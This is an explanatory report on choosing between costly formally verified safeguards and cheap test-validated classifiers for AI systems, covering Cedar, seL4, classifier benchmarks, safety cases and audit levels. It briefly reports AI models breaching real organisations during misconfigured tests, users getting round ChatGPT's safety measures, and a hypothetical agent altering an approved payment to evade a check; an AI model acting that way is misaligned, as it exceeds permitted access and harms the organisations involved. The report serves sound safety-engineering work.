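# Choosing between expensive verified and cheap partially validated safeguards for AI systems

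## What the choice is and when it arises

A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that screens users' requests, a monitor that watches a system at work, an access rule that keeps it out of certain accounts, and an isolated environment from which its actions cannot reach the outside world. Developers can't afford every safeguard, and they know much more about how well some work than others. Engineers have a mathematical proof or have checked every possible case for a few safeguards, but they have only test results for most. Proof tends to be expensive and to cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A developer with a limited safety budget may therefore have to choose between an expensive safeguard that it can trust within narrow bounds and a cheap one that covers far more of what can go wrong but might not work very well.

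A verified safeguard is one that engineers have shown, by proof or exhaustive checking under stated assumptions, to meet an exact written specification of what it must do. A partially validated safeguard has undergone only limited tests, which may not represent real use.

### A proved access rule and a tested classifier

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a small example of verification. Developers use it to write rules about who may do what. For example, a rule might let users change task lists they own, or stop interns from creating new ones. When someone attempts a sensitive operation, the application sends a request to Cedar's authorizer, which checks it against the rules. The authorizer allows the request if at least one permitting rule applies and no forbidding rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the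 team wrote a compact model of this logic in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. The team then proved several facts about the model, including that a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one and that the authorizer denies any request that no rule permits. The model of the authorizer and of the evaluator, which works out whether a rule applies, is 897 lines long, and the proofs are 347 lines. The proofs hold for every request and every set of rules possible in the language, including ones that testers would not think to try.

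The evidence for a classifier, a model that labels an input or output as harmful or harmless, is quite different. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models. The developer supplies a written content policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons its way to a label. OpenAI tested the models on messages that people had already labelled. One test set was *ToxicChat* (2023), which contains around 10,000 messages that real users typed into a chatbot demonstration. Human annotators judged 7.22% of them toxic. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9% for the two models on this set. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

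An F1 score like that does not show how many harmful messages a classifier misses. A classifier scores about 80% if it flags 93% of the harmful messages and 70% of its flags are correct, but also if it flags 70% of the harmful messages and 93% of its flags are correct. It misses 7% of the harmful messages in the first case and 30% in the second, which matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it. The messages also come from only two weeks in the spring of 2023, and the annotators looked only at the first exchange of each conversation. The result is some evidence for a developer whose users hold long conversations with a newer system, but it is unclear how much.

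### What "verified" leaves open

Safeguards range from proved to tested, and even Cedar relies on a good deal of testing as well as proof. The proofs are about the Lean model. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, which the team has not proved correct. Instead, the team generates millions of random inputs and checks that the program and the model agree. This testing, along with random tests of parts that have no model, uncovered 21 bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues report that it also missed some, including a mistake in how the Rust evaluator carried out one of the Cedar language's operations. Another error, which could make Cedar's rule-checking tool run forever, also escaped testing, and the team found it only while constructing a proof.

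Other methods fall between the two options by starting with a tested safeguard and adding a proof. Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) to send out personal information, and enforcing the rule depends on a detector that sometimes fails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes a proved upper limit on the probability that such a rule is broken. The limit holds however the detector's errors correlate with one another. Someone still has to supply the detector's failure rate, presumably from tests, so any error in that rate carries over to the guarantee.

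Even a complete proof shows only that a safeguard meets its specification, and the specification may not capture what people wanted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example. A retailer's agent may grant bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited-edition products. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule blocked, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. Cedar would enforce either version faithfully. AWS offers an analysis tool that reports such changes, but a person has to decide which version the business meant.

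Some intentions cannot be stated exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that formal rule languages cannot express instructions such as "do not share sensitive data", because what counts as sensitive depends on context. Such a language can easily express a limit on refunds, but it cannot express a ban on misleading customers. This is a large part of why verified safeguards cover so little.

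Guarantees also depend on assumptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control what agents may do, lists the conditions each mechanism's guarantee requires. The AWS product checks each tool request that passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools, so its guarantee doesn't cover requests that take another route.

### What the budget has to carry

The upfront cost of a safeguard is mostly engineering. The Cedar team wrote about 1,700 lines of model, 5,700 lines of proof and many tests, alongside about 15,700 lines of production code. Traditional classifiers need a different kind of engineering. OpenAI describes staff curating thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content and retraining the classifier whenever the policy changes.

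Running the safeguard costs money too. A classifier that reads a written policy each time it runs spares the developer the retraining, but it uses more computing on every message. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. For a product with many users, these running costs may eventually far exceed the engineering costs, even if the safeguard was cheap to build.

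Safeguards also add delay, since users wait while a check runs. Cedar's production authorizer took a median of 10 microseconds per decision in the team's tests, too little for users to notice. Reasoning about a policy takes far longer. OpenAI reduces the delay by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look and, in some circumstances, by running the slow check alongside the conversation without holding up the reply.

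Finally, safeguards refuse harmless requests, which makes the system less useful. Of all a safeguard's costs, this is the one a developer is most likely to leave out of the budget, because no one bills for it. A developer can usually reduce wrongful refusals by making a classifier more lenient, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten publicly available guard classifiers and found one family that passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. Verified rules can also block legitimate requests. In another of AWS's examples, one rule lets an agent refund certain customers up to $100, while a second forbids refunds below $500 to the same customers. The second rule takes precedence, as the proof guarantees, so those customers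 never get the refunds that the first rule was meant to allow.

### Coverage, effectiveness and residual loss

Comparing safeguards this different takes a common measure. Start from the expected loss: the harm a system would do in a year with no safeguard, in money, averaged over how likely each harm is. The coverage of a safeguard is the share of that loss which arises in situations the safeguard is designed to handle. Its effectiveness is the share of harmful cases within its coverage that it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through, or one minus the effectiveness. Residual loss is what remains once the safeguard is in place. Writing L for the unprotected expected loss, c for coverage and e for effectiveness,

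residual loss = L × (1 − c × e).

Coverage is measured in money, so a rare kind of incident can make up most of it, while effectiveness is measured in number of cases. Multiplying the two is valid only if the cases the safeguard misses are, on average, no worse than the ones it stops. If a classifier catches the minor cases and misses the ruinous ones, the formula overstates the classifier's benefit.

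Suppose that forbidden refunds account for a quarter of the expected loss from the retailer's agent. A verified rule that stops all of them removes 25% of the loss, but it doesn't reduce the loss from misleading advice or leaked addresses, which make up the rest. A classifier that covers three quarters of the loss removes more, 37.5%, even if it stops only half of the harmful cases there.

In general, a broad safeguard removes more loss than a narrow perfect one when its effectiveness exceeds the narrow safeguard's coverage divided by its own. For the retailer, that threshold is one third. If forbidden refunds had made up 60% of the loss, the threshold would have been 80%, and the mediocre classifier would have removed much less loss than the perfect safeguard. The choice therefore depends heavily on where the loss occurs, which varies with the business and its users and which neither a proof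 nor a benchmark measures. This comparison leaves out price and assumes the classifier's effectiveness is known.

### Current practice

Developers mostly choose tested safeguards, and they use several at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that developers increasingly combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors. With this approach, called layering or defence in depth, harm occurs only if every safeguard misses it. In an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that developers layer safeguards because each technique has limitations on its own, and warned of important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

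Formal verification has seen little use in production systems, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Proofs that a model will satisfy a safety condition assume that test conditions match deployment conditions, and they do not yet scale to large models. According to the same report, experts disagree considerably about how promising the approach is.

That finding needs a small qualification, because proving things about a rule engine outside the model is much easier than proving things about the model itself, and products built on such engines are now on sale. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the general release of its Cedar-based controls for agents to 3 March 2026, a month after the report came out. The release doesn't show that the controls are being adopted, and Cedar's proofs concern how the engine combines rules, which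 falls far short of proving that an agent is safe.

The choice between a verified and a partially validated safeguard therefore arises only when three conditions hold. Someone must be able to write a specification for at least part of the harm, since otherwise there is no verified option. The partially validated safeguard must cover harms that the verified one does not, or be cheaper by enough to matter. And the budget must be too small for both, as it often will be when developers bear only part of the harm their systems cause. A developer that can afford both must instead decide how to combine them.

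### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's AI system would cause an expected loss of $100m a year without safeguards. The developer has a safety budget of $11m for the year. Two safeguards are available, V (verified) and P (partially validated), but together they cost $12m, so the developer cannot buy both.

| | Safeguard V | Safeguard P |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10m | $2m |
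| Coverage | 40% of the loss | 90% of the loss |
| What its performance depends on | Its assumptions hold | Its tests represent real use |
| Probability of that | 95% | 50% |
| Effectiveness if so | 100% | 70% |
| Effectiveness if not | 0% | 20% |

The costs include engineering and a year of computing, delay and wrongful refusals. Counting V as useless when its assumptions fail is a harsh simplification, because part of a safeguard will often still work when an assumption fails.

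Real classifiers have shown wider gaps than the one between P's two possible values. The classifier that did best overall in Young's comparison was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public collections and 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. The set of new prompts was small and the study is one person's preprint, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Ordinary differences between test and use can matter too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to a prompt, as many deployed systems do, changed input classifiers' verdicts in about 11% of cases on average. P's developer has test results but does not know whether P is the kind of classifier whose performance drops sharply outside the tests.

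## Recording what each safeguard covers and how good its evidence is

In the worked example, V's supplier would probably send the developer a specification, a proof and a list of assumptions, while P's supplier would send scores on some test sets. These are hard to compare, so the developer should describe both safeguards in the same form before looking at prices. Each record should state what the safeguard must do, how much of the expected loss that covers, which version the developer would run, what evidence shows that it works, and what could make that evidence out of date.

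No standard form exists yet for recording a safeguard's coverage and evidence. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that developers have no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, adds that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions. A developer can still put together a usable form from several partial proposals.

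### From a requirement to a decision

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Each step should leave the developer with something in writing.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must do. Company policies usually address users, for instance by forbidding them to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The institute recommends rewriting such a rule as a claim that the safeguards must prevent users from doing this. It also recommends stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes. Evidence can show that such a claim is false, which it can't do for a ban. For a verified safeguard, the specification already states the requirement in this form.

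The next step is to write a plan that lists the safeguards. The institute distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep out people who would misuse it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Maintenance safeguards are easy to forget when comparing prices, and a classifier looks cheaper if nobody has budgeted for updating it. The procedure doesn't cover protection against theft of the model.

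The third document sets out the evidence, which may include red teaming (organised attempts to defeat a safeguard), tests on existing datasets, and automated searches for weaknesses. The institute wants third parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Red teamers can attack one safeguard or the whole set. A developer choosing between V and P needs results from testing each one alone, because a good result for the whole set doesn't show which safeguard stopped the attacks.

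The developer then writes a plan for retesting the safeguards at regular intervals, since people keep finding new ways around them. Finally, it combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

These steps help a developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough, but they don't rank two candidates. A developer with a limited budget therefore also has to record how much each one costs and the delay and wrongful refusals it causes. The steps also concern deliberate misuse. For an agent that might cause harm by mistake, the developer can follow the same steps but describe the situations in which mistakes are likely, instead of describing attackers as the institute recommends.

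### Writing the argument down

The justification in the institute's last step is close to what safety engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, describes how AI developers could do the same. For current systems, developers could argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, they would have to argue that effective safeguards are in place or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause one.

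Writing out the argument for a safeguard shows which step is weakest. For P, the argument is roughly that it stopped 70% of harmful cases in tests and real cases resemble the test cases, so it will stop about 70% of real ones. Test scores support the first step, but the developer gives the second only a 50% chance of being true. More tests on the same kind of case would add little evidence for the second step.

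In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, so a developer would need to adapt them before using them to judge V or P in a finished product. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November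 2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### A ladder of guarantees

A supplier can call almost any safeguard "tested", so a record needs a finer scale of evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks methods of checking an AI system by the strength of the guarantee they can give.

| Level | How someone checks the system |
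|---|---|
| 0 | No method that yields a quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | An automated tool that changes its inputs in response to the system's outputs |
| 5 | The same, with the tool also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | A probabilistic search that would reach every possible input if it ran forever |
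| 7 | A combination of levels 5 and 6, which can search the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains unsearched after a finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

At level 1, testers try whatever occurs to them. At level 2, a standard test set lets other people audit the results and compare systems. The search gets more thorough from level 3 to level 5, but nobody can say how much of the space of possible failures remains unsearched. Levels 6 and 7 promise complete coverage only in the limit of infinite time, so they are of little help to a developer who has to meet a launch date. Level 8 is the important change, because a tester can stop after a week and calculate how much remains unsearched. At level 9, the true probability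 of failure cannot exceed the stated limit, provided the assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8. They add that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since a small program can check a proof that no human could follow.

One product can have evidence at several levels. Cedar's proofs seem to belong at level 9 or 10, while the random testing of its Rust program is nearer level 3. OpenAI's scores on ToxicChat are level 2 evidence. The limit that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute is a level 9 result that may depend on level 2 tests of a detector. The record should therefore give a level for each piece of evidence, and a reader should trust the overall claim no more than the weakest piece it depends on.

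Human red teaming doesn't fit the ladder well. A skilled attacker who tries whatever looks promising is doing ad hoc testing, which is level 1, but may find failures that thousands of random variations on a template would miss. Below level 8, the ranking describes the testing method more than it measures how much anyone has learned.

The ladder also grades only the method of checking. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the specification separately, from 0 to 7. A policy in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, as OpenAI's policy-reading classifiers do, gets a 2. Hand-written formal rules for a few properties, such as a limit on refunds, get a 3. Level 7 would be a complete statement of what people might want in every context. A third scale, from 0 to 5, grades the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without a world model,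 a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. It can establish that no refund above the limit goes through, but not that customers come to no harm.

World models can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose engineers have proved that a system meets its specification for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

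(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If the chance of error is 0.1% each week, the guarantee has about a 95% chance of lasting a year, which is also the figure for V's assumptions. A developer can use the same calculation to check whether a claimed 95% is believable, given how often its own systems change.

A high level on the ladder doesn't make a safeguard a good purchase, because V would rank above P even if V covered only 1% of the loss.

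### What to ask about the tests

Suppliers should report the same measurements so that the developer can compare their safeguards. GovAI recommends that developers report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless prompts that the safeguard blocks. Reporting these figures would avoid the ambiguity of F1 scores. The breakdown also matters because a classifier can perform well on average but fail in the category that accounts for most of the loss.

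Even a detailed score is of limited use if testers examined a different system from the one people will use. GovAI therefore wants a separate report for each major deployment, since a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different groups. GovAI also proposes trusted-access programmes that would deliberately loosen restrictions for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to compensate. A record should name the exact configuration, including whatever the product adds to each prompt, because retrieved documents can change a classifier's output and testers who used bare prompts would have missed this.

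The test cases may also differ from real ones. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. In the same report, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same conditions. The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. The record should include the source and age of the test cases.

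Attackers adapt their methods to the safeguard they face, so it matters whether the testers did too. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Hiring red teamers only partly solves this. NIST warns that an organisation may lack a real attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that imitating one realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. GovAI asks developers to report how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how well the model performs once they have. If a bypass leaves the model much less capable, each missed case does less damage, so the formula for residual loss will overstate the remaining loss.

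Whoever pays for a test may influence what the developer gets to read. NPR found that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), reports that evaluators usually get non-public information through individual contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The record should include who chose the tests and whether the supplier could have withheld a bad result.

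Results also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it and users change their behaviour. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge, and specify how requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse. Proofs need a similar expiry condition. Cedar's proofs stay valid over time, but a guarantee that depends on every tool request passing through one gateway ends when someone connects a tool by another route.

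### How far an auditor could see

When an outside auditor vouches for a safeguard, the developer needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, a small team typically spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The team can catch basic failures in safety measures, but not gaps between documented practices and what staff actually do. At the second level, auditors work for months, rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. They can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

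The third level requires continuous access over several years, and someone other than the company must pay the auditors. The fourth level's conclusions should hold even if a well-resourced company cheats whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues don't consider either level feasible today. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

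They estimate that an audit costs $300,000–$600,000 at the first level and $1m or more at the second, but describe these figures as loose and very uncertain. In the worked example, the second-level audit would cost at least half as much as P. These audits examine a whole system or company, so a developer that wants evidence about one classifier may be able to buy it for less.

A record needs separate entries for these levels and for the ladder of guarantees, because they measure different things. A supplier may claim to have a formal proof, which is a level 9 method, but refuse to let anyone run the proof checker, so the developer has only the supplier's word for it. Conversely, an honest auditor with complete access may report that the only evidence for a safeguard is a few ad hoc tests.

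### Recommended, used or evaluated

Many safeguards are well regarded, but few measurements support them. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources on programming in which people describe what they want and a language model writes the code. The safeguards here are controls on the generated code, such as test suites and sandboxes (isolated environments for running it). Only 76 of the sources were peer-reviewed. Of the 146 that dealt directly with the practice, 58 were empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most of the rest were experience reports, position pieces, or conceptual and secondary work. Siddeeq and colleagues list evaluating safeguards as a task for future research.

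They also warn against counting mentions as if they were measurements. Their review uses one kind of label for findings that many sources report and another for findings about outcomes. The second kind takes into account whether the reported effects agree. A developer can make a similar distinction by recording whether people have only recommended a safeguard, have used it, or have measured what it stops, because ten articles recommending a sandbox aren't evidence that a particular sandbox works.

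### A completed record for V and P

The record below applies these questions to the worked example. It uses the numbers given earlier, and its other details are also fictional. V is a rule engine that checks an agent's tool requests, and P is a classifier that reads the agent's inputs and outputs.

| | Safeguard V | Safeguard P |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No tool request may break the written access rules | Block messages that break the company's content policy |
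| Coverage | 40% of the loss | 90% of the loss |
| Cost | $10m | $2m |
| Status | In use and evaluated | In use and evaluated |
| Best evidence | Proof (level 9) | Standard test sets (level 2) |
| Key assumption | Every request passes through the engine, and the running program matches the proved model | The tests represent real use |
| Probability that it holds | 95% | 50% |
| Effectiveness if it holds | 100% | 70% |
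| Effectiveness if it fails | 0% | 20% |
| Deployed configuration tested? | Yes, with random inputs | No, only the classifier alone |
| Source of test cases | Random generation; the proof itself covers all requests | Public collections of prompts |
| Did testers adapt? | Not to the running program | No |
| Who did the work and paid? | Supplier; an outside reviewer reran the proof checker | Supplier |
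| Reassess when | Anyone adds a tool, a route to a tool or a rule | The model, the policy or the users change, or a new attack appears |

The doubt about V concerns a few conditions that engineers can name and inspect, such as whether a tool request can reach its target without passing through the engine, so the developer can reduce it by examining its own software. The doubt about P concerns the unknown difference between public test prompts and the messages that real users will send, and reducing it requires new data.

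A record with several entries marked "unknown" may be honest. The developer should worry more about a record that describes a safeguard as verified without attaching the specification, or that gives a success rate without separating missed harmful cases from blocked harmless ones. A coverage entry should also give each topic's share of the loss, since a classifier can cover nine topics out of ten and miss the one that causes most of the loss. Without dates and version numbers, the developer can't tell whether the results still apply. If a supplier reports no failures, the developer should ask how hard the testers tried to find them and whether they were free to report what they found.

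## What full verification costs and what it guarantees

In the worked example, V's best evidence is a proof. To produce such a proof, engineers write a specification, build a mathematical model of the safeguard and its surroundings, prove that the model meets the specification, and list their assumptions. The proving step usually costs the most, but errors found afterwards tend to come from the specification, the model or the assumptions.

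### Verifying one small rule

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company wants no payment above $1,000 to go out without a manager's approval. The specification could be:

for every payment p that has gone out, amount(p) ≤ $1,000 or a manager has approved p.

Even a short specification can leave something out. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. A specification that only requires the output to be in ascending order and as long as the input would accept a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. Also requiring every number in the output to appear in the input rules that program out, but would still let the list 1, 0, 1 come back as 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. A supplier could prove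 that its program meets any of these specifications and truthfully call it verified.

Next, the engineers describe the payment software as a set of states and the steps between them. They also have to describe its surroundings, and it is safest to assume as little as possible about them. In the model, the agent may request any payment at any time, and managers may approve it or ignore it. But the engineers do have to assume that only managers can write to the approval record and that money leaves the company only through this software.

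The proof can be simple. The rule holds at the start because no payment has gone out yet. The engineers then show that no single step can break it, so no sequence of steps can either. Only one step sends a payment, and the software takes that step only after checking the amount and the approval.

Now suppose the software instead checks each payment when it enters a queue, and lets the agent edit queued payments. The agent could change a $900 payment to $9,000 after it passes the check, and the payment would go out unapproved. The proof would fail at the editing step, which shows the engineers where the bug is.

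Engineers can also use model checking, in which a computer examines every state the model can reach. Suppose the model records three yes-or-no facts about each payment: whether it exceeds the limit, whether a manager has approved it, and whether it has gone out. One payment then has 8 possible states, three payments have 512, and ten have more than a billion. Engineers therefore keep such models small and have to argue separately that the small model represents the full system.

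Eslamimehr (2026) applies model checking to a similar rule in *SAGE*, a design for controls around generative AI. Under this rule, the system may disclose information to an outside party only with a valid authorisation and human approval. Classifiers and monitors can't reach an authorised state through any sequence of steps in the design, so a faulty classifier can't authorise a disclosure by itself. The checks cover two simplified models of the design and leave out theft of the AI model's weights, tampering during training, and attackers who deceive the authorised staff. Such deception would matter a great deal for the payment rule too.

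### What the proof leaves open

The best-known verified program is probably seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) list three ways security proofs fail: the logic may be wrong, the assumptions may be unrealistic, or the proved property may not mean what people thought it did. They consider faulty logic a non-issue for seL4, because a computer checks every step of the proof.

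The payment rule can fail in the third way. Say a manager approves a payment of $1,500 and the agent then raises it to $15,000. A manager has approved the payment, so it satisfies the specification and the proof is still correct. The proof would also be correct if the agent made twenty payments of $900 to one supplier, or if a manager approved a large payment to the wrong supplier without reading it.

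Unrealistic assumptions are harder to notice, because they concern things outside the program. Klein and colleagues proved that a program running on seL4 can't change memory it has no permission to change, but the proof assumes that someone has configured the system to match the intended permissions. They also proved that the kernel protects confidential data, but their model of the machine doesn't include time, so the proof gives very little assurance that a program can't infer a secret from how long something takes.

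In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A proof that isolation software works doesn't help if someone configures the software wrongly. The seL4 team partly addressed this problem by including the configuration in the verification. Engineers describe the intended permissions in a formal language, and a start-up program creates them. The team proved that the program's design either halts or produces the described configuration, but had not yet proved that the program's code follows the design.

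### How verified software has performed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. In more than eight months, the team found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

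Some of these bugs were serious. One server crashed when a request arrived in more than one piece. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs. One specification failed to guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once when the network duplicates a message, which in a payment system could mean paying a supplier twice.

These connecting parts are typically only a few hundred lines long, so ordinary testing can cover them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so it is unclear how many new bugs the tests would catch.

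Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a machine, allow a more direct comparison. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A blog post, *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), quotes the paper's findings on one of these compilers, CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no mistranslations in CompCert's development version of early 2011, and no other compiler did as well. CompCert also had none of the bugs in the middle stage of translation that the team found in all the others.

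Later tests of the same kind showed a smaller difference. One run of a million random programs detected no mistakes in CompCert or in two unverified compilers, GCC and Clang. Years of testing and repair may make an unverified program nearly as reliable as a verified one on the kinds of input that testers generate. They provide much less assurance about other inputs, which is a problem if attackers choose the inputs.

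Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many known in mature unverified ones. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post about the study, Jones (2017) objected to this comparison. He argued that researchers should compare verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, and ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. A developer choosing between V and P has much the same question. Neither the compiler study nor the distributed-systems study answers it, because neither held spending equal.

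### The price of a proof

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, according to the original paper (Klein et al., 2009). The 2014 account breaks down the effort that went into building the kernel and proving that its code follows its specification.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Formal models, including the specification | 0.5 |
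| Proof that the detailed design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code follows the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

That came to $362 per line, or roughly $3m. The $10m price of V in the worked example is about three times as much, but it also includes a year of computing, delay and wrongful refusals. Much of the seL4 money went on tools that later projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take only 8 person-years, or $127 per line, which they put at twice the effort of conventional engineering with no assurance. *Verified Software Can and Will Be Cheaper Than Buggy Stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 side, compares seL4 with Pistachio, a well-engineered kernel that makes no assurance claims. It reports that seL4 cost two to three times as much, leaving out the investment in tools. All the kernel figures come from people with a stake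 in verification, and the $127 is a forecast.

The price of a proof depends more on the length of the specification than on the number of lines of code. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* cites a finding that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, at least when people write the proofs by hand. The post's own data fit this only loosely. The specification of seL4 is 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, another verified system. Its proof is 6.9 times as long, compared with the roughly 8.3 times expected from the square. But CertiKOS, a third system, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof four times as long.

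If the relationship holds even roughly, a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. This helps explain why verified safeguards tend to be narrow. Extending V to cover more of the loss could require a disproportionately large amount of extra proof, even where someone can write down the extra rules.

Dividing a system into independent modules reduces the proof effort. If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, splitting a specification of size S into k equal parts reduces the total from S² to k × (S/k)², or S²/k. Four parts would need a quarter of the effort. The real saving is smaller, because engineers must also specify how the parts interact and prove that they work together. According to the same post, seL4 hardly benefits from this because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. A set of access rules that don't affect one another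 should be easier to divide.

Later changes also have to be verified. For seL4, a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three more days to verify. A new system call took a day to design and write, and about a week to verify. Changes that affected many other parts took the most work. One of them altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, 17% of the original proof effort. A developer whose agent gets new tools every month should therefore ask what it costs to renew V's proof, since the purchase price may not include it.

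For this money, the seL4 team also found 144 defects in the kernel's C code during verification. Student projects and work to move the kernel to another processor had already uncovered 16 before verification began in earnest. None of these was a deep flaw in an algorithm. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could crash the kernel or create security holes.

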